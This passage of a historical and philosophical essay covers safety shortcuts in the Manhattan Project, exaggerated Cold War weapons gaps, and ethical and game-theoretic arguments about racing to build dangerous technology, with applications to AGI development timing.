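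The three physicists still allowed for a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable. Their report is dated thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Bethe said that calculations had settled the matter before the test. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for Trinity. But Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

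Before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought it had. Later work supports Bethe. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, using reaction rates far above the measured ones. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, called ignition "completely impossible".

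According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer kept working on the bomb while physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, because they feared Germany would build one. Continuing did not cut corners on safety, since only a test could have ignited the atmosphere and they had an answer before they held one. A more serious criticism, made in Ord's (2022) *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is that secrecy ruled out external review and the physicists had a motive to find their bomb safe.

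Ord compares the ignition question with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected five megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would not contribute. An error of that size would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but not the hundred-millionfold shortfall in energy. Ord's remedies would still have required little effort. Oppenheimer could have asked one group to make the strongest case against proceeding and another to analyse the problem independently, without breaking secrecy.

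### Compton's limit

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about the risk in an article for *The American Weekly* based on a conversation with Compton. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than about three in a million, in a passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower. H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and Bethe replied there that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's figure.

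No known calculation could have produced either number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no probability, nor anything from which to derive one. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that he did give the figure. Bethe said in his reply to Dudley that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Compton's 1956 memoir sets a stricter condition, that nobody should ever make atomic bombs unless Oppenheimer's group reached a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

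Compton's ranking of the outcomes is better documented than the limit of three in a million. In a recollection that Ord quotes, Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He reached this ranking without any theory about future generations. If he believed that giving up the bomb would make a Nazi victory ten percentage points more likely, a limit of three in a million would mean that he considered extinction about 33,000 times worse than that victory.

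A limit of three in a million is still lax by some standards. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, without counting future people. Kent argues that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, peacetime physics experiments should carry a risk of no more than about one in 10^15 a year.

Compton's comparison also left out the possibility, which Ord mentions, that a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere too. If the danger had been real, stopping the American project would have removed only part of it, and a warning to German physicists might have done more good. Albert Speer recalled that Heisenberg never gave him a definite answer about whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth might become a glowing star.

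### Fallout at Trinity

In 1940, Frisch and Peierls predicted that the wind would spread a bomb's radioactive debris, and recommended an organisation to measure it and warn people. In June 1945, Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned that radioactive dust might fall on towns near the Trinity site and force an evacuation. Hirschfelder later said that "very few people believed us" (quoted in *Fallout from the Trinity nuclear test*). Less than a month before the test, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, persuaded Groves to set up a monitoring team.

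Groves was impatient with safety planning. According to the Nuclear Museum, when the physician James Nolan presented the safety plans, Groves asked whether he was some kind of "Hearst propagandist", meaning a writer for William Randolph Hearst's sensational newspapers. Groves still approved the monitoring and told the governor of New Mexico that an evacuation might be necessary, but nobody warned the civilians who might have to leave. *Project Trinity, 1945-1946* lists monitoring posts in four towns and a detachment of 144 to 160 men to move civilians.

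The cloud from the Trinity test drifted north-east. One monitor, Arthur Breslow, wrote that day of the "danger of an immediate evacuation" as his readings rose, but the consensus was that the levels did not require one. The monitors measured their heaviest fallout in a place they called Hot Canyon, 20 miles from the explosion. The dose on the ground there came to 139 rad over two weeks, likely enough to cause illness. The Army's survey had missed several ranch families, including the Ratliffs, a couple who lived near the canyon with their grandson. The families showed little external injury, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office, but livestock suffered burns, bleeding and hair loss.

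A few days after the Trinity test, Warren wrote to Groves that the fallout had potentially been a very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wanted any future test to be at least 150 miles from where people lived. The National Security Archive has published the letter.

The extent of the harm from the fallout is disputed. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) accuses the government of negligence and a cover-up, and cites a 1947 letter to Warren about some 35 infant deaths in August 1945. Infant mortality in New Mexico was 89.1 per 1,000 births in 1944, 100.8 in 1945 and 78.2 in 1946. These figures are weak evidence about Trinity, because they cover the whole state and more than half of 1945 had passed before the test. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of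 the thyroid.

Secrecy explains much of this, because a public warning would have revealed the test. Groves also wanted records in case anyone sued. The timing had more to do with the Soviet Union than with defeated Germany. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues had been under incredible pressure to finish before the meeting. They went ahead with the test on a night of thunderstorms, after delaying it by an hour and a half.

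### The plutonium injections

By 1944 workers at Los Alamos were inhaling and swallowing small amounts of plutonium. Doctors could detect it in urine but did not know how much remained in the body. In August a vial burst and a chemist, Don Mastick, got some plutonium in his mouth. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, then asked Oppenheimer for a research programme. Oppenheimer agreed, but preferred that any experiments on animals or people take place elsewhere. In March 1945 Los Alamos staff asked for a hospital patient to receive one to ten micrograms of plutonium.

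On 10 April 1945, doctors at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium-processing town in Tennessee, injected 4.7 micrograms of plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker in hospital with broken bones after a car accident. By July 1947, doctors there and in Chicago, Rochester and San Francisco had injected 18 people. A presidential committee that examined the records in 1995 found evidence of consent in only one case, the last.

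The injections differ from the other decisions because their purpose was safety. Hempelmann needed the results to decide when a worker had absorbed too much plutonium, and the patients bore the risk. The doctors' main precaution was to prefer people who would probably die before any cancer could develop, but they applied it badly. Cade had no fatal illness. Doctors in San Francisco injected Albert Stevens on 14 May 1945 because they believed he had terminal stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and lived for another twenty years.

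The doctors could not have feared a German bomb much in April 1945, and only three of the 18 injections took place before Japan surrendered. The rest followed because plutonium production continued and the programme had patients, staff and an unanswered question. Secrecy protected the programme from objections. In April 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered that no document on human experiments be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

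### The deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Los Alamos physicists measured how close a piece of plutonium was to a runaway chain reaction by placing neutron-reflecting material around it by hand. On the night of 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian returned to the laboratory to continue such an experiment. He was 24, and he broke the safety rules by working alone except for a security guard. He had stacked tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core when his instruments showed that adding another brick would start a runaway reaction. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the core. He took the pile apart with his hands and died 25 days later.

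The laboratory then required at least two people for these experiments, and instruments with audible alarms. These measures did not prevent another accident on 21 May 1946, when Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment on the same core with seven other people in the room. He had removed the spacers that the normal procedure called for, and used a screwdriver to keep a half-shell of beryllium from closing as he lowered it over the core. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin threw it off, but died nine days later.

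Daghlian's core had been intended for a third bomb against Japan, so his experiment had begun as war work, but after the surrender nothing required him to finish it that night. Slotin faced no wartime deadline either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and he was showing a colleague how to take over his work. He had performed the experiment about a dozen times, and Fermi is said to have warned him that he would be dead within a year if he continued. Professional bravado is a good explanation for the risk he took. After his death, the laboratory stopped doing these experiments by hand and operated the equipment from about a quarter mile away.

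### Causes that outlasted the race

The race may still have contributed indirectly to the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin. Physicists had learned to work by hand when every week seemed to matter, and they kept doing so after the urgency had passed. They had not slowed down after Germany's surrender either. If habit was the cause, safety measures dropped during a race do not return when it ends unless somebody decides to restore them. Daghlian's death gave Slotin's colleagues a reason to do this, but they made only modest changes.

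Rivalry with the Soviet Union is a less convincing explanation. It affected the date of Trinity and gave the government a reason to keep the laboratory open, but there is no sign that Slotin or the doctors in Rochester were thinking about a Soviet bomb. Secrecy better explains the risks taken at Trinity and in the injections, because it kept the ranchers and patients from objecting. It hardly applies to Slotin, who knew the danger well and was the person most at risk.

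The Manhattan Project is enough to show that people cut corners without longtermism, but not how much each of the other causes contributed, because the same general, the same secrecy and the same war affected nearly every decision. The best comparison is between Los Alamos before and after the surrenders, though it is imperfect because many experienced people left in late 1945 and those who remained may have had less supervision. The project also cannot show whether a group of longtermists would have behaved better or worse.

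The Manhattan Project weakens one possible test for longtermism, which is whether builders guard against extinction before they protect workers or bystanders. The project's leaders repeatedly checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but they did not warn the ranchers downwind of the Trinity test. To set those priorities, Compton and his colleagues needed only the common belief that the end of humanity would be far worse than anything else. The same pattern at an AI company would therefore be weak evidence that its leaders are longtermists.

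## Imagined and real gaps in the Cold War, 1949–1975

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Franck committee had foreseen this timing, but most American officials had expected a longer lead. According to *Are you really in a race?*, one American estimate was that the Soviets would need a decade. Two months before the test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Americans, who had earlier overestimated Germany, had underestimated the Soviet Union. Some of them wanted to respond with a much larger weapon.

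### The hydrogen bomb

Teller had promoted the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, since 1942. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, they could delay it only by some years. After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed its whole programme. In a memorandum reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners described a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. They asked their scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

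Those advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer as chair. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once it worked, anyone could make it larger by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, though the same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use.

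Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit never to build the Super. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi preferred a commitment that depended on the Soviet response. They proposed a joint pledge, which they thought could work without inspectors because instruments outside the Soviet Union would probably detect a test. In 1954 testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash version of it. He added that they had told the commission their opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

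The six also answered the race-to-build rationale. They conceded that the Soviets might succeed, but thought an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the sprint formula, they accepted that q might be high and argued that r_rival was hardly higher than r_none. When those two risks are nearly equal, even a small extra danger from sprinting outweighs the benefit of building first.

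President Truman overruled opponents of the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb partly powered by fusion in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. This time the rival program was real, because Soviet physicists had started work before Truman's decision. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it.

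If Sakharov was right, the pledge would have failed. The majority's argument is stronger because it did not depend on Soviet restraint, and by 1953 the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs to retaliate with. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York concluded that the committee had been basically correct. York had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed hydrogen bombs, so he had no obvious reason to favour the bomb's opponents.

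Several of the opponents then worked on the bomb. Fermi did calculations for it at Los Alamos, as did Bethe, who had opposed it from outside the committee and hoped to find that it was impossible. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, changed some minds, as did a better design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951. Oppenheimer testified that the new design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. His remark concerns the physics, not the Soviet Union, and recalls the curiosity that Rotblat had noticed at Los Alamos. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought that his own father was the only person who had left the hydrogen bomb programme in protest. His father designed factories and, like Rotblat, kept quiet about his reasons.

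### Five hundred bombers, then five hundred missiles

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 of the new Bison long-range bombers flying past at an air show. Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of what followed. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they had shown. By 1956 the official estimate was that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

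The analysts also calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the important American targets, and assumed that the Soviets wanted to. CIA economists came to doubt the Air Force's estimate of Soviet production because the serial numbers on the bombers' tails ended in 0 to 4 and never in 5 to 9. This suggested that the factory was building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviets had only 30 of these bombers in 1956, while the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500.

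The CIA economists won the argument only when the Air Force had a new Soviet threat to worry about. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a presidential panel delivered the Gaither Report, which warned of a coming "missile gap". The official estimate that month was that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. Kaplan found no solid evidence for this figure. He concludes that the Air Force had in effect taken its estimate of the number of Soviet bombers and applied it to ICBMs.

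If the forecasts had been right, the Soviets would have had enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate. The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that the CIA later concluded the Soviets had.

| Date | Most agencies, forecast of February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Most agencies, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
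|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The Army and Navy had the same evidence as the Air Force but made much more accurate estimates. They also had less to gain from a high estimate, which would have justified a bigger Air Force budget at their expense. High estimates served commercial and political interests too. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was underestimating the Soviets, and Symington took the complaint to the agency's director. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he was president. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile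 Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend.

Even honest analysts found it hard to show that something did not exist, as Groves had in 1944. Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and he could find no sign of them. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not covered enough of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the CIA sent a U-2 to photograph several suspected sites, including Plesetsk in the north. The Soviets shot it down, and the flights over their territory ended.

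Satellites replaced the U-2 that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

### The number four

A 1963 estimate, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, confirmed that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers. Popular accounts often say that a 1961 estimate had already found just four Soviet ICBMs. The American Prospect (1994) makes this claim, and *Are you really in a race?* dates the discovery to 7 June 1961. The estimate of that date, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), described Soviet testing as deliberate and not a "crash" effort, but still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. The sharp reduction came on 21 September, when the estimate published in the State Department's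 *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gave a range of 10 to 25. The Air Force dissented with a figure of about 50. Analysts did not firmly identify the launch site at Plesetsk until 1962.

Ellsberg told The Real News Network that in September 1961 people at the Pentagon showed him a new estimate, which he was not cleared to see, that the Soviets had four intercontinental ballistic missiles. A month before, he had learned that the head of Strategic Air Command believed they had 1,000.

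Since 1958 Ellsberg had worked on preventing a Soviet surprise attack at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He describes the group there as very clever people who thought they understood the danger better than the generals or the president did. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. His starting salary matched the highest his father had ever earned, but he told a former teacher that he would gladly have done the work for nothing.

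Ellsberg and his colleagues had assumed that Soviet leaders were, in his phrase, Hitler with nuclear weapons, and would make every effort to gain the ability to destroy or blackmail the United States. His colleagues had regarded the Army and Navy's low estimates of Soviet missile numbers as close to treason. But the Soviets had built only four missiles in the four years since their first test, when they could have built many more. Ellsberg thought this "virtually demolished" the premise that they were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

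The number supports a narrower conclusion than the one Ellsberg drew. According to the September estimate, the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were huge and cumbersome, while they developed a better one. The estimate also said that they had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, and still wanted several hundred ICBMs. Four launchers show that the Soviet Union was not rushing to gain the ability to disarm the United States in 1961, but they are much weaker evidence about its aims in Europe or its plans for the rest of the decade.

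The new evidence affected American plans less than it did Ellsberg's views. By his account, an official study of the evidence examined only whether American forces were adequate, not whether they might be too large. The government also had reasons to build missiles that did not depend on how many the Soviets had. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, could not justify more than about 400 of the new Minuteman missiles, but he settled on 1,000 because he thought Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer. An economist advising Kennedy valued the missile programme as a way to raise government spending in a recession.

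### A Soviet mistake about American germ weapons

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme, and his administration destroyed the stockpile. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons and which both countries signed in 1972. According to *Are you really in a race?*, this was part of why the Soviets broke the treaty and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

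Fermi and Rabi had trusted a pledge on the hydrogen bomb because other countries could detect a test from far away. A laboratory growing anthrax produces no such signal, and the convention provided for no inspections, so the Soviets had no easy way to check Nixon's word. The false belief also suited the many military and industrial officials who lobbied for the Soviet programme to grow, and they had little reason to look hard for evidence that the Americans had stopped.

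### Belfield's warning

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, drew several of these cases together in *Are you really in a race?* in 2022. He argued that Szilard and Ellsberg, who both hated nuclear weapons, each joined a sprint against a totalitarian rival that was not sprinting. The people around him who worked on AI risk reminded him of Ellsberg's colleagues at RAND, including in their long hours and neglected pensions. He feared a similarly mistaken sprint to build AGI, which he thought would most likely be American and prompted by fear of China.

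Belfield's first lesson is to make sure that the rival is sprinting before joining a sprint, and the missile gap supports it well. His second, to be wary of secrecy, needs qualifying. He writes that classifying the 1961 estimate helped keep the myth alive, and secrecy did stop Ellsberg from telling his colleagues what he had heard. But the build-up continued after the truth became public. The columnist Joseph Alsop published the main conclusion in *The Washington Post* four days after the September estimate, putting the Soviet force at well under 50 ICBMs, and a senior Pentagon official announced American superiority in October.

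The third lesson is that scientists have power over such projects and should not give it up easily. One reader objected that the scientists of 1939 had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken purpose. Belfield replied that he meant scientists should not promote a sprint merely because it seems inevitable, and should be willing to leave when the race turns out to be imaginary. The hydrogen bomb shows that scientists' advice may achieve little if they are not willing to leave. Truman overruled the most eminent physicists in the country within three months, and several of them then helped him.

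Belfield's claims about what would otherwise have happened are less secure. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because no government would have spent so much in peacetime and because the Soviets caught up only through espionage. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, only two or three years later than it did. His estimate assumes that Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb would work, so the delay could have been longer without the Manhattan Project. But Britain had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practicable, and it tested its own in 1952. A delay of several years is plausible, but Belfield's figure of ten is a guess.

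He also suggests that fear of the missile gap brought American ICBMs forward by about five years, but his own timeline counts against this. The United States first tried to launch an Atlas in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet ICBM test and five months before the Gaither Report. The fear can explain why the country built so many missiles so quickly, but not why it began developing them.

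### The case against the warning

A reader pointed out that both of Belfield's main cases supported his view, and that he mentioned errors in the other direction, such as estimates that put the first Soviet bomb too late, only in passing. There is good evidence that such errors were common. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, checked 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971. The middle of the predicted range was too high only twice. For ICBMs, it averaged about two-thirds of the number the Soviets eventually deployed. Even during the missile gap, he adds, Americans underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much as they overestimated the number of ICBMs.

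Albert Wohlstetter had a stake in the question, because his own RAND studies had helped make the danger to American bombers famous. Many of the 51 predictions he examined also concern the same Soviet build-up in successive years, so their errors are not all independent. Still, his figures show that governments do not always exaggerate their rivals' strength. He suggests that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials towards underestimating the Soviets instead. The figures also show that Penkovsky's warning was right, and that anyone who had concluded from the four launchers that the Soviets would never compete would have been badly wrong by 1970.

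In most of these cases the rival did have a programme. The Soviets were working on bombers, ICBMs and a hydrogen bomb, but the Americans misjudged their numbers and timing. The one exception was the American biological weapons programme, which the Soviets believed was continuing after it had ended in 1969. A rival may therefore be trying to build a weapon without being about to win, and the case for a sprint depends on both being true.

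Another reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that an Allied project was a reasonable precaution given what people knew in 1939. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin, and also defended American decisions made around 1957 to 1959. He was interested in the fact that the work continued even after accurate information arrived in 1944 and 1961.

Belfield answered the complaint about his examples by saying that he had not tried to find out whether mistaken sprints are more common than mistaken failures to sprint, and would like someone to investigate. He had wanted to give people who know little history two memorable stories, so that they would check whether a race was real before joining it. The missile gap is enough to justify checking, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the next claim of a race is to be false. Even when the claim is true, as it was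 for the hydrogen bomb, the existence of a rival is not enough to decide whether to sprint.

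## What ethics and game theory say about racing, 1973–2026

Several opponents of the hydrogen bomb worked on it after Truman decided to go ahead. Scientists in that position can reason that the weapon will exist with or without them, so joining does no harm and may do some good. Philosophers examined this argument in the 1970s, and later writers built mathematical models of how people in a race affect one another.

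### George the chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, part of a 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart, the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

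This is a race-to-build rationale applied to a single job. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce, will tell George to accept because his family gains and the weapons research slows down a little. Williams objected that they think this is obviously right. Their reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do rather than what other people do, which he connected with integrity. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that Williams thought people who give their own commitments no more weight than anyone else's don't really have commitments.

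Williams did not claim that George must refuse. He told George to consult his commitments but gave him little other help in deciding. A utilitarian can reply that George should ask whether those commitments are worth having.

The utilitarian case for accepting is strong because George replaces someone worse. Suppose the keener chemist would do ten units of weapons research a year and George would do six. By taking the only job, George reduces the total by four units, as long as the other man doesn't find weapons work elsewhere. But suppose George founds a second laboratory, and the first one responds by raising its output from ten units to twelve. The world then gets eighteen units instead of ten, even though George is still less keen than the other chemist.

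Williams thought George's example wouldn't influence other people, because George was too obscure and their motives were probably already fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a junior chemist, but not for a famous scientist or the founder of a company.

The appeal to integrity also has a problem when joining speeds up others. At its best, it lets George refuse with a clear conscience, because the other chemist is responsible for their own actions. But the founder of the second laboratory could use the same reasoning to disown the two extra units at the first, even though he caused them. Integrity doesn't always favour staying out, because someone whose deepest commitment is to prevent a catastrophe may feel bound to join.

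### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the scientist's excuse in a 1975 paper (published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). His scientist works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says truthfully that if he didn't do the work, someone else would. Glover noted that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could say the same. The excuse is a problem for consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. As Kagan (2011) puts it in *Do I Make a Difference?*, they can condemn an act only when it makes a difference.

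A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejected it, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused. Ignoring how others will behave can also be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country disarmed.

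Glover preferred to look for effects that the excuse overlooks. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful anyway. Accepting also makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues, and refusing on principle makes it slightly less so. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive an employer for years, and the dishonesty may spread. But Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still have a good case for accepting.

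His paper also answers people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss any one bandit causes, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. Speed is also a matter of degree, so if a thousand equally productive researchers together bring AGI forward by a year, each of them has brought it forward by about nine hours.

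Glover's most useful idea for understanding races is the "spiral", in which the number of people who do something influences how many others do it. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A race can begin in the same way, as each new entrant gives the next one a reason to join. Refusals can spread as well. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less" (quoted by Stafforini). De Silva prevented any such effect at Los Alamos by forbidding Rotblat to explain why he was leaving.

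"Someone else would do it" does not justify joining a race when joining starts or feeds a spiral. The excuse depends on everyone else behaving the same whether or not I take part, but in a spiral my joining changes what they do.

According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover also discussed the danger that, if people generally accepted the excuse, they would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the suggestion that those who understood the genuine exceptions should keep them secret. The founder of an AI company can hardly keep such reasoning secret, because recruits and investors will ask why the company is building something its founder thinks dangerous. Competitors hear the answer too, and can use it to justify racing against the founder.

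### What longtermism implies about speed

For consequentialists, how much to hurry also depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

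Bostrom advised utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" rather than develop technology as fast as possible, as the preceding argument might suggest. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of having it is worth ten million years of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

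Bostrom considered separately the person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms only to people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, if nobody alive today will benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would shorten the lives of people now alive by an average of about 40 years, which makes it a terrible disaster but not the only one that matters. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people now alive would live long enough to benefit, perhaps because technology had stopped them from ageing. Speed then becomes important, because everyone who dies before the technology arrives misses an enormous benefit.

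Suppose that AI, once it works safely, would prevent the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year. A one-year delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion).

Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore accept a two-year delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, because a cut of 1.5 points is enough to justify the delay. They should reject a ten-year delay with the same reduction, because it would need to cut the risk by 7.5 points. If a further 100 trillion people will live in the future unless humanity goes extinct, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only 0.00006 points, and the ten-year delay is easily worthwhile.

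The threshold is that low only if waiting is otherwise safe. If nuclear war and pandemics carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and AI would remove it, a longtermist should want each year of delay to reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. In a 2021 essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder weighs these dangers against each other. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

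Longtermism gives builders less reason to hurry than concern for people alive today or for their own lives does. An executive who wants AI soon in order to cure diseases or escape old age is not reasoning as a longtermist.

### When a rival's victory would last

There is an exception if a rival would use AI to establish a permanent tyranny. That would be an existential catastrophe too, even without extinction, so longtermism raises the stakes of losing the race as much as the stakes of an accident.

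Suppose a year's delay reduces the risk of extinction by two percentage points but makes the rival ten points more likely to win, and a quarter of the rival's victories would lead to permanent tyranny. If such a tyranny is as bad as extinction, the delay adds 2.5 points of existential risk and removes two, so a longtermist should oppose it.

This argument depends on the tyranny being permanent. On Bostrom's timescale, a thousand-year tyranny would take up a millionth of a billion-year future. A longtermist should accept almost no extra risk of extinction to avoid it, though people who would live under it might accept a good deal. Longtermists who want to race therefore need evidence that the rival is close and malign and that its rule would last.

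They should also compare the rival's rule with what might happen if their own side won. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, because superintelligence would make coercion and manipulation much easier, but they point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home too. If a quarter of the rival's victories and a tenth of one's own would end in permanent tyranny, the ten-point shift in the example adds only 1.5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, and the delay is worthwhile again.

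### The best date for people alive today

Twenty-three years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) worked out the person-affecting case in detail. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

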